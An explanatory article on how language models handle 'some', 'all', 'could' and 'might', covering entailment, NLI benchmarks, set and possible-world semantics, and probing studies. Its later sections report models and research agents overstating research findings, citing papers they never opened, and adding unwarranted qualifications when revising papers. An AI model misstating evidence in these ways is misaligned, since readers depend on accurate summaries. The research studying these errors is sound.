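# How language models handle "some", "all", "could" and "might": errors in quantifier and modal inference, and the tests that measure them

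## What "some", "all" and "could" mean, and when one sentence follows from another

Quantifiers, such as "some", "all", "most", "few" and "more than three", express how much of a group has a property. Modals, such as "could", "might", "must" and "probably", express what is possible, necessary, permitted or likely. These words help determine what a reader may conclude from a text. "Some of the blocks are red" does not imply that all of them are, and "she could have left" does not imply that she left. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have to make the same inferences when they summarise a report or answer a question about it. A summary that turns "some patients improved" into "the patients improved" misstates the report. Researchers have tested models on such inferences since the late 2010s. The results depend heavily on the model, on how it had to answer, and on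 which answers the researchers counted as correct.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

The usual standard for the right answer is entailment. A premise entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premise is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) defines this more precisely using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The conclusion has to be true in every possible world where the premise is true. Word meanings stay fixed across worlds, and only the facts vary. "Tom is thin" therefore entails "Tom is not overweight" because of what the adjectives mean. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" because of the sentences' form, so the inference would hold with any other pair of adjectives. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern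 and Zhang, 2024) tests only this formal kind of inference, which depends only on the meanings of logical words such as "not", "something" and "must". The step from "all" to "some" is also formal, since it doesn't depend on what kind of things the sentences describe.

Natural language inference (NLI) turns the idea into a task. The input is a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" that it must be false, and "neutral" that neither holds. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus known as SNLI, with 570,152 pairs, by showing workers a photo caption and asking for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.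 Their instructions gave these examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The dogs may be fully grown, and there may be no stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

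One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Much of the trouble with "some" and "could" likewise involves inferences that are valid in only one direction.

The couch example also depends on the convention that both captions describe the same scene. Otherwise, some other pets could be sitting on a couch while these dogs run. Bowman and colleagues adopted this convention and illustrate the need for it with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but they are neutral if "a boat" can mean any boat. A test that doesn't specify which reading to use has no single right answer for many sentences with "a" or "some".

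Test builders also disagree about how certain an entailed hypothesis has to be. NLI began in 2005 as a challenge called "recognizing textual entailment". Its guidelines, reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), require only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". For MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs from ten genres, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used a stricter definition in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, asking for a sentence "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". Researchers' instructions to chat models still differ in this way. The prompt in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines entailment as "definitely true", while the one in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines it as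 "most likely true". Suppose ninety-nine of the hundred blocks in a bag are red, and Ann draws one without looking. "Ann drew a red block" is neutral by the strict wording and an entailment by the loose one. Only the strict wording fits the logic of "some" and "all", because a single exception decides the matter.

A test's gold label, the answer it counts as correct, usually comes from a vote. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of their pairs and accepted any label that got at least three of the five votes. All five agreed in 58% of cases. Agreement was weakest on "neutral", with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the problem to the category itself, which combines pairs on unrelated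 topics with pairs whose hypothesis is merely more specific than the premise. "Neutral" is also the correct label when the premise says "some" and the hypothesis says "all", or when the premise says "could" and the hypothesis says "did", so weak agreement on it matters here. One MultiNLI premise describes children who tend their gardens and gain a new appreciation of the land; the hypothesis is "All of the children love working in their gardens", and the four annotators who checked it all chose "neutral". Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this kind of labelling "entailment by democracy". They accept it as a description of how people use language, but point out that it gives no norm for judging an inference, so a model could score well by copying common human mistakes.

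### Quantifiers as relations between sets

Logic does supply a norm for "some" and "all". In "some blocks are red", the quantifier links two sets, the set A of blocks and the set B of red things. The definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives them, are short:

- some(A)(B) is true when A ∩ B ≠ ∅, that is, when A and B share at least one member;
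- all(A)(B) is true when A ⊆ B, that is, when every member of A is also in B.

In *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) used the same definitions to sort the quantifiers in three English NLI collections, including SNLI and MultiNLI. About 10% of the hypotheses contained a quantifier, and more than 90% of those quantifiers were "some", "all" or plain numbers.

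Take five blocks on a table.

| Block | Colour | In A (blocks on the table) | In B (red things) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yes | yes |
| 2 | red | yes | yes |
| 3 | blue | yes | no |
| 4 | red | yes | yes |
| 5 | red | yes | yes |

Blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 are in both A (the blocks) and B (the red things), so "some of the blocks are red" is true. Block 3 is in A but not in B, so "all of the blocks are red" is false, however many of the other blocks are red. This arrangement proves that "some" does not entail "all", because an entailment allows no case where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. If block 3 were red too, "all" would be true and "some" would still be true, because the definition of "some" sets no upper limit, although listeners often take it to suggest "not all".

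"All A are B" implies "some A are B" only if A has at least one member. If A lies inside B, that member is in both sets, which makes "some" true. If there are no blocks on the table, "all blocks on the table are red" is true by definition, because the empty set lies inside every set, but "some blocks on the table are red" is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle took "all A are B" to imply that there are As, whereas modern logic does not. *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2022) states the condition explicitly, saying that "all" entails "some" provided the first set is not empty. In ordinary talk hardly anyone speaks of all the blocks on an empty table, so a test can reasonably count "all, therefore some" as an entailment. Answering "neutral" because there may be no blocks is pedantic,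 but correct in modern logic.

### Modals as quantifiers over possible worlds

The standard account of modals uses the same two relations, with worlds in place of blocks. Holliday and colleagues compare "every boy is sitting", which concerns all the boys in some group, with "it must be raining", which concerns all the worlds in some set. Let E be the set of worlds compatible with what the speaker knows, and P the set of worlds in which a sentence p is true. Then "might p" is true when E and P share at least one world, and "must p" is true when E lies inside P. Each word can be defined using the other and "not", as can "some" and "every". Hacquard's handbook chapter *Modality* (2011) explains that "John may be home" amounts to denying that John must be out, just as "some student is home" amounts to denying that every student is out.

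That something could have happened does not entail that it did, as an example with three possible worlds shows. Ann's coat is missing from its hook, and a colleague knows nothing else about where Ann is. In world 1 she has left the building, in world 2 she is in the meeting room wearing the coat, and in world 3 she is in the archive wearing it. All three worlds fit what the colleague knows. Suppose world 2 is the actual one. If the colleague says "Ann could have left", meaning "for all I know, she left", the sentence is true because world 1 fits what the colleague knows. But "Ann left" is false, because she is in the meeting room.

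For the other direction, suppose world 1 is actual instead. "Ann left" is now true, and world 1 itself makes "Ann could have left" true. This works for any sentence, because the actual world is always in E. The reason given in *Still going strong* (von Fintel and Gillies, 2021) is that nobody can know something false, so nothing a person knows can exclude the actual world.

| Blocks | Worlds |
|---|---|
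| "All are red" yields "some are red", if there is a block | "Ann must have left" yields "Ann might have left", if there is a world in E |
| "Some are red" does not yield "all are red" | "Ann might have left" does not yield "Ann must have left" |
| "Block 2 is red" yields "some are red" | "Ann left" yields "Ann could have left" |
| "Some are red" does not yield "block 2 is red" | "Ann could have left" does not yield "Ann left" |

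The parallel holds line by line, but its lower half depends on someone having picked out block 2 by number. No block on the table has a special status, whereas the actual world does among worlds, because every plain statement of fact is about it without naming it. A reader can therefore overstate "might" as "must" or as "did", and reading it as "did" turns a possibility into a reported event.

Ordinary speakers' reactions do not always match these truth conditions. "It might be raining, but it isn't" sounds like a contradiction, but Mandelkern's *Modals and conditionals* shows that if it were one, the classical rules for "and" and "not" would make "might p" entail p. "It might rain and it might not" would then entail that it will rain and will not. The sentence must therefore sound odd for some other reason, and there are at least four competing explanations. A test writer who pairs "it might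 be raining" with "it is not raining" has to choose between the strict truth conditions, which give "neutral", and speakers' tendency to hear a contradiction.

The meaning of "must" is even more contested. By the definition above, "it must be raining" entails "it is raining", since E lies inside P and the actual world is in E. But "John must have left" sounds weaker than "John left", and many linguists have concluded that "must" covers only the most normal of the worlds compatible with the evidence, which may not include the actual one. Von Fintel and Gillies disagree, pointing out that "It must be raining but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory, and that a person who has ruled out boxes A and B can conclude "so it must be in C" without doubt. On their view, "must" signals that the evidence is indirect. Their opponents have found real examples in which a writer follows a "must" with "but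 I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies grant that these sound acceptable, but reply that the range of possibilities under consideration shifts partway through. This reply is coherent but doesn't settle the dispute, so a test should not count "neutral" as a plain error when it asks whether "it must be raining" entails "it is raining".

### Knowledge, rules and abilities

The examples so far are epistemic, meaning that they concern what is possible or certain given what someone knows. The same words have other uses. *Deontic Modals* (Carr, 2016) illustrates three of them with the sentence "Jochen could drink whiskey".

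- On the epistemic reading, Jochen may be a whiskey drinker for all the speaker knows.
- On the deontic reading, which concerns permission and duty, the rules allowed him to drink it.
- On the ability reading, he was capable of drinking it.

Different meanings of "must" and "could" involve different sets of worlds. For permission and duty, these are the worlds in which people keep the rules, and the actual world is often not among them. "Visitors must leave by six" can be true while a visitor sits by a bed until seven. As Carr writes, people sometimes fail to do what they ought to do, so a "must" of duty does not imply that the thing happens. For the same reason, "did" does not imply "could" in the sense of permission. If Ann left against orders, "Ann left" is true, but "Ann could leave", meaning she had permission, is false. For ability, the past tense adds a complication, because "was able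 to" often suggests that the person did it.

Sentences about duties also show that the simple account needs refining. In the encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language*, von Fintel imagines a city whose bylaws forbid double parking and fine anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" seems true. But in worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks and nobody pays, so the simple account would make the sentence false. The linguist Angelika Kratzer solves this by first holding the facts fixed, including the double parking, and then ranking the remaining worlds by how well they comply with the bylaws. Robin pays in the best of those worlds, so the sentence is true even if Robin never actually pays.

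"Might" is nearly always epistemic, but "could" and "must" have other readings too, and a reader can tell which one applies only from context. A test item that uses "could" without that context may therefore have different correct labels on different readings.

### The systems under test and how they answer

Most of the early evidence concerns encoders, chiefly BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which convert text into lists of numbers. Researchers fine-tune an encoder, or train it further, on thousands of labelled pairs so that it assigns one of the three labels to a new pair. The fine-tuned model outputs only a label, and it has learned whatever conventions the annotators followed. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned both models on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other collections. Kalouli and colleagues tested word prediction instead, without using labels. They hid a word in sentences with "all", "some"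 or "no" and compared the words that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, predicted for the gap. A failure on this test does not show how the same model would do after training on the labelling task.

Chat models don't need such training because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models whether one sentence could be inferred from others. In direct answering, the models replied at once with only "yes" or "no", so "no" covered both neutral and contradiction. The models made fewer mistakes with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for written intermediate steps before the answer.

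Reasoning models have this built in. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe them as systems that developers train with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that spend extra computation on each question before answering. They count OpenAI's o-series, GPT-5 and its successors, DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models, and Google's Gemini family among these systems. An instruction to give only a letter, like the one in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, keeps explanations out of the reply, but a reasoning model may still have worked through the problem beforehand. A 2024 score for a chat model that had to answer at once is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 reasoning model, even one from the same company.

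## Telling "some" from "all" and from statements with no quantifier

Kalouli and colleagues ran an early test of these words by having BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT fill gaps in sentences. The test included 238 pairs of sentences with different quantifiers, such as "All cooks ___" and "No cook ___". If there are any cooks, a word that makes one of these sentences true makes the other false, so a model that has learned what the quantifiers mean should predict different words for the two gaps. But the top prediction was the same in 27% of pairs for BERT and ALBERT and in 25% for RoBERTa. Within the top ten predictions, the overlap was 40% for BERT and 31% for the other two.

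These figures combine pairs that contrast "all" with "no" and pairs that contrast "some" with "all", such as "Some shoes have ___" and "All shoes have ___". Overlap in the second kind is an error only if "some" means "some but not all", a reading that listeners often add. Under the set definition, "soles" completes both sentences truthfully, so we can't tell from these figures how often a model confused "some" with "all". A low overlap can also be misleading. ALBERT predicted much the same words after "all" whether the sentence was about cars or buildings, so it may have used one stock list of words for "all" and another for "no".

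To find out why the predictions overlapped, Kalouli and colleagues measured how similar BERT's vector for each predicted word was to its vectors for the other words in the sentence. After "All insects have", the vectors for the predicted body parts were not similar to the vector for "all", but those for ill-fitting predictions such as "died" were. The researchers concluded that a strong association between content words, here between insects and their body parts, leads the model to ignore the quantifier. Their explanation concerns models from 2018 and 2019, and it doesn't show what a model would answer if asked whether all the blocks are red.

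### Blocks on a table

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, examined that question in ten small vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text and had between two and eight billion parameters. The 900 text items paired each of 150 short descriptions of objects, such as 20 blocks on a table, with six questions. For the picture items, an image generator produced 200 pairs of scenes, one where all the objects shared a property and one where only some did. The researchers checked every pair by hand, rejected 60, and built 840 items from the rest.

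Padmanabhan and colleagues had the models answer directly. They took the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and computed P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). The table shows the six conditions for one description, and the answers of an imaginary model that says "no" whenever the question contains "all" and "yes" whenever it contains "some".

| Blocks on the table | Question | Correct answer | Crude habit |
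|---|---|---|---|
| 20 red | Are all of them red? | yes | no (wrong) |
| 20 red | Are all of them blue? | no | no |
| 12 red, 8 blue | Are all of them red? | no | no |
| 12 red, 8 blue | Are all of them blue? | no | no |
| 12 red, 8 blue | Are some of them red? | yes | yes |
| 12 red, 8 blue | Are some of them blue? | yes | yes |

In text, all ten models were almost perfect when the blocks were mixed and the question was about "all". But many of them failed when all 20 blocks were red and the correct answer was "yes", often with accuracy at or below chance. They did well when all the blocks were red and the question was whether all were blue. The result with mixed blocks is therefore not enough to show that the models never infer "all" from "some".

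The errors point to a bias towards "no" on questions about "all", but not on questions about "some", to which the models readily said "yes". A model that took "all" to mean "some" would say "yes" to the mixed blocks, and these models did not. A model that could not compare the numbers in the description would make mistakes on both mixed and uniform blocks, but almost all of these models' mistakes were on "all" questions whose answer is "yes". This pattern looks much like the crude habit in the table, which gets five of the six conditions right and would score 83% on the text items without comparing any numbers. Near-perfect rejection of "all" for mixed blocks is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the model also accepts "all" when it is true.

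The test has a similar gap for "some". The correct answer to every "some" question is "yes", because the researchers included no question such as "Are some of the blocks green?", so high scores in those two conditions could come from a habit of agreeing. In mixed scenes, where only some of the objects had the property, several models wrongly accepted "all" noticeably more often with pictures than with text, apparently in part because they had trouble seeing the exceptions.

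Only the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL (2025) were nearly perfect in every condition, in both text and pictures; the 2-billion-parameter version was not. The failures were therefore limited to particular small models that answered immediately. The 4-billion-parameter model's success shows that the task requires neither a very large model nor written reasoning.

### Statements with no quantifier

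A harder test of the two successful models added generics. A generic is a general statement with no quantifier, such as "bears are dangerous", that tolerates exceptions. Meeting one unfriendly dog barely weakens the belief that dogs are friendly, though it disproves "all dogs are friendly". Grammar doesn't reliably identify generics, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that no known language marks them explicitly. "A goldfish has a bad memory" is a generic in the singular, while "Mosquitoes are torturing me" has the plural form usual for generics but is only about particular mosquitoes.

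Generics also don't fit the kind of definition that works for "some" and "all", which depends only on which members two sets share. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although no male duck lays eggs, so the generic cannot mean "all". It cannot mean "most" either, since roughly half of all ducks are male. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. Every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. If a large enough share made a generic true, "ducks are female" would also be true, yet speakers reject it. The truth of a generic depends on something besides numbers, perhaps whether the property is characteristic of the kind, but philosophers and linguists still disagree about what that is.

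It is therefore unclear how strongly a generic supports a conclusion about one individual. If we are told that bears have a certain hormone, a particular bear probably has it, but might not. "All bears" would mean that this bear has it, while "some bears" would not tell us whether it does.

In 2002, Susan Gelman, Jon Star and Jonathan Flukes tested whether children draw these distinctions. After checking that the children recognised the animals in the pictures and knew the difference between "all" and "some", they told them that all bears, some bears, or just "bears" had an unfamiliar property. They then asked whether a particular bear in a picture had it. Children aged four and over, like adults, extended the property most readily after "all", less readily after the generic "bears", and least readily after "some". They evidently did not treat the generic as equivalent to "all" or "some".

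Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two Qwen3-VL models. They kept the preliminary checks, since a model that can't recognise a bear can't show what it infers about bears. The recognition check used five pictures of each of 1,222 categories, with four questions about each picture, three of them about things that weren't in it. The two models answered all 20 questions correctly for about 64% and 65% of the categories. The researchers then chose 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object from the categories that both models had mastered.

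They then attributed ten properties to these categories, all invented so that the models could not rely on stored facts. Some were obvious nonsense ("are daxable") and others sounded scientific ("has the T9 hormone"). A typical question was whether "my bear" has the T9 hormone, given that all bears have it. With four wordings and three kinds of premise, this made 12,000 text items. Another 60,000 items replaced "my bear" with a picture of a bear.

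In both text and pictures, the two models gave "yes" the highest average probability after "all", a lower one after the generic and the lowest after "some". The probability after a generic was also lower for objects than for living things. This fits the fact that people mostly use generics about animals, though nobody seems to have run the original human experiment using objects. The models match people only in the order of these probabilities, which doesn't establish that they were cautious enough after "some", where any confident "yes" is a mistake.

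The researchers also looked for the distinction inside the 8-billion-parameter model. Each layer of a model computes a new list of numbers for each word in a sentence. The researchers gave the model plain statements with no question, took the list at the end of each statement, and reduced it to the two dimensions along which the lists varied most. To separate meaning from wording, they paired each kind of statement with one of similar meaning: "all bears" with "every bear", "some bears" with "certain bears", and the generic "bears" with "a bear". Sorting by wording alone would have produced six separate clusters. In the early layers, the six forms were mixed together. From about layer 13 of 36, forms with similar meanings moved closer together, and in layer 18 the two forms in each pair overlapped while the three pairs were well apart.

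This suggests that the model encodes something like the scope of a statement, but not that it uses this information when it answers. A causal test would alter the model's internal state, for instance by moving the representation of a "some" sentence towards those of the "all" sentences, and check whether the model became more likely to extend the property. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not run such a test. They caution that reducing the data to a few dimensions can favour some kinds of feature over others.

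### How summaries broaden research findings

In all these experiments the researchers chose the quantifier and the model only had to react to it. A model that writes a summary has to decide for itself how broad a statement to make. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten chat models, the oldest from 2023 and the newest from early 2025. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

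- it was a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no quantifier or mention of the people studied;
- it stated the result in the present tense, where a past tense would have tied it to the sample;
- it recommended an action, where a description would have reported only what happened.

Peters and Chin-Yee give an example involving the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 restated this as dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the period and the comparison with placebo.

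Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the model was asked only for a summary, and then when it was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
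| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy led every model in the table except Claude to generalise more. Across the whole study, it almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Telling the models to work "step by step" made no significant difference. The most frequent change was from a statement with a quantifier to a generic, and changes towards narrower claims were rare.

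Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference in generalised conclusions between the original texts and the summaries by any Claude model. This is not strong evidence that Claude models avoid overgeneralising, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which received only the plain request, produced generalised conclusions in 40% of its summaries. That was twice the rate in the originals, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

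People also exaggerate research, so the researchers compared model summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models in this comparison (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. Press officers, who have more reason to advertise a result, might have generalised more than the experts did.

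These rates measure departures from the source's wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true, and some probably were. Their decision to count a change from past to present tense as broadening a claim is also open to dispute. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many readers would accept that as a fair paraphrase, but dropping the dose and duration of a treatment is harder to defend.

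### Why passing the block test is not enough

A model can answer every question about blocks correctly and still write such summaries. Suppose that 120 of the 200 patients in a trial improved. Asked whether all the patients improved, the model correctly answers "no". Asked for a summary, it writes "The drug relieves symptoms". The two responses are consistent, because a generic can be true despite exceptions, and the 80 patients who did not improve may count as exceptions. The block test contains no generics, so it cannot detect the step from "some" to a generic.

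The harm comes from how readers interpret generics. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which students understood generics as covering almost all members of a kind. So if a writer uses a generic based on a modest majority, a reader may understand it as something close to "all", even if the writer never inferred "all" from "some".

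Much of the broadening in summaries also involves no change of quantifier. The description of who or what the researchers studied often sets the limits of a finding. Even if a result held for every young person in the dulaglutide trial, it might not hold for all young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary that drops the details of the trial makes the claim about the wider group. In the block test, the set stays the same because every question is about the blocks on the table.

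A summary also has to be short and readable, which may lead a model to prefer a broad sentence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its 50 answers. Of the people who made a choice, only 6% chose the generic, and most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 often justified its choice by describing the generic as direct and easy for non-experts to use. These may not be the real reasons for its choice, but if they are, the preference is about style, and better handling of "all" and "some" would not remove it. DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4% of its answers, so the preference is not common to all models.

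The same experiment compared how people and models interpret generics. The participants, 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, rated conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Psychologists rated the generic versions about a third of a point less broadly applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about half a point less. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point more broadly applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek half a point more. The gap was larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher than laypeople did. Some of the models' higher ratings may be justified, because a model may have been trained on other studies that support a finding, and DeepSeek often cited such knowledge. But a model that treats a narrow result as broadly applicable may fail to preserve the result's limits.

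### Research agents and revised papers in 2026

Overstatement persists in models released since then, although the rates vary widely. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They extracted each report's main conclusions, collected the evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and had a language model score each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

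One recurring pattern, which the researchers call scope expansion, resembles the step from "some" to a generic. A report stated that models of a certain design "require substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance features of the training data. The cited papers showed that some such models needed less computation in particular comparisons. Others had as many parameters as their rivals or more, and could be more prone to overfitting when data were scarce.

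The scores also cover faults unrelated to quantifiers, such as combining separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, and they depend on fine judgement. In a sample, a human annotator gave a rating of 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the scoring model had rated that high. The differences between systems are large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

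Part of the problem is that the agents open few of the documents they cite. On the same set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search results for the rest. An agent that never opens a paper can't report a limitation stated in its body. Reading the abstract may not be enough either. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), a language model rated how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a summary could match the abstract and still overstate the finding.

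Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone had much less effect. The earlier finding that asking for accuracy backfires came from giving older systems a brief warning against inaccuracies. These results show that it does not hold for every instruction or model.

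Some recent models also err in the opposite direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. From GPT-5.5 on, OpenAI's models added clearly more qualifications that the paragraph didn't support than the original authors had. GPT-6 Astra went furthest, weakening or narrowing 38% of the authors' claims and retracting another 8%. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no such qualifications. When asked only to polish the text, none of the twelve models added such qualifications.

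Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers, and both judged most of its outright retractions warranted. But when they examined 60 qualifications added by GPT-6 Astra and two other models, both judged 36 redundant, often because the original sentence had already limited the claim.

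## Most, few, many and numerical quantifiers

A single block can show that "some" is true or that "all" is false, but quantifiers such as "most" and "more than ten" require counting. Cui and colleagues define them with the same kind of sets as before, where A is the set of blocks and B is the set of things of the colour in question. In the table, #X is the number of members of a set X, and A \ B contains the members of A that are not in B. The examples use 20 blocks, 12 red and 8 blue.

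| Quantifier | True when | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than k | #(A ∩ B) > k | More than ten blocks are red. | 12 > 10 |
| k% | #(A ∩ B) = k × #A / 100 | 60% of the blocks are red. | 12 = 60 × 20 / 100 |
| most | #(A ∩ B) > #(A \ B) | Most blocks are red. | 12 > 8 |
| few | #(A ∩ B) < #(A \ B) | Few blocks are blue. | 8 < 12 |

The conditions for "more than k", "k%", "most" and "few" are all exact, but the one for "few" doesn't fit ordinary usage, since 8 blocks out of 20 hardly count as few. A lower fixed threshold wouldn't help, because the threshold for "few" depends on the subject. If 8 of the 20 passengers on a flight fell ill, a newspaper would report that many passengers fell ill.

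*Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) defines "many" as true when #(A ∩ B), the number of As that are B, is above some number that is large for the context, and "few" as true when it is below some number that is small for the context. "12 of the 20 blocks are red" therefore entails "most of the blocks are red", but we can't tell whether it entails "many of the blocks are red" without knowing the context. A test of "many" and "few" can measure only how well a model agrees with speakers or with a definition that the researchers chose.

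### Quantifiers in the standard inference sets

Cui and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were slightly less accurate on hypotheses that contain a quantifier, about a tenth of the total, than on all hypotheses. BERT scored 83.3% on hypotheses with a quantifier and 84.4% overall, while RoBERTa scored 85.5% and 87.3%. The table shows the results for some of the quantifiers, with counts added up over all the test sets.

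| Quantifier | Hypotheses | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| a plain number | 1,688 | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| all | 611 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| some | 517 | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| more than k | 85 | 73.0% | 68.2% |
| most | 78 | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| few | 46 | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| less than k | 24 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| k% | 18 | 94.4% | 72.2% |

"Most" and "few" are among the weaker categories for both models, and Cui and colleagues conclude that quantifiers expressing a proportion seem harder than those expressing a count. The samples are too small to be strong evidence. With 78 hypotheses, the margin of error for "most" is about ten points either way, as large as BERT's shortfall. The researchers also note that BERT beat RoBERTa by 22 points on "k%", but the difference is only four hypotheses (17 correct against 13). In one collection, SNLI, "most" occurred in a single hypothesis, so BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa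 100%.

Their multilingual results have the same problem. A multilingual version of BERT scored lowest on "most", at 57%, but this figure comes from nine English hypotheses and their translations into five other languages.

The comparison also does not isolate the quantifier. A model can mislabel a hypothesis that contains "most" because it misunderstands another word, so a controlled test has to make the label depend on the quantifier.

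### GQNLI, a set built to be hard

Cui and colleagues built such a test, GQNLI, from ten premises in existing collections. They adapted the premises to include quantifiers, wrote simple hypotheses, and kept 100 pairs on which a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI was wrong or unsure. They then swapped words other than the quantifiers, such as "dogs" for "cats", which brought the set to 30 premises and 300 hypotheses, with the three labels equally common.

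In one premise, two thirds of six children wear red tops and one third wear green. The hypothesis is that between 80% and 90% of the children do not wear red tops. Only two of the six (33%) do not, so the hypothesis contradicts the premise. A DeBERTa-v3 model labelled the pair correctly but mislabelled it when the researchers changed red to beige and green to cyan. The model can't have relied on the arithmetic, which is the same in both versions.

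The same DeBERTa-v3 model scored highest of those the researchers tested, but it got only 42.7% overall, against 33% for guessing. RoBERTa's low score of 28.2% reflects how the researchers chose the items. The other models played no part in that selection and did little better, though they had trained on much the same data and so may have shared RoBERTa's weaknesses. The 300 hypotheses are also variants of 100, which makes the lead over guessing less certain. The results for single quantifiers are unusable because there are too few examples. "Few", for instance, occurs only nine times in the whole set, and scores on it ran from 0% to 67%.

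Many of the items test more than the meaning of a quantifier. In 63 of the original 100, the model has to work out which groups are contained in others. One premise describes six dogs, of which three brown ones, a black one and a white one are running, and the model must decide whether it follows that one dog sits. The sixth dog may be sitting or doing something else, so the answer is "neutral". Some labels also depend on a vague word. Another premise describes twelve singers, fewer than half of them from Argentina and one from Cape Verde, and the question is whether several do not come from Chile. Strictly, "fewer than half" could mean none, so only one singer is certainly not Chilean. A reader who assumes a few are Argentinian could reasonably answer differently.

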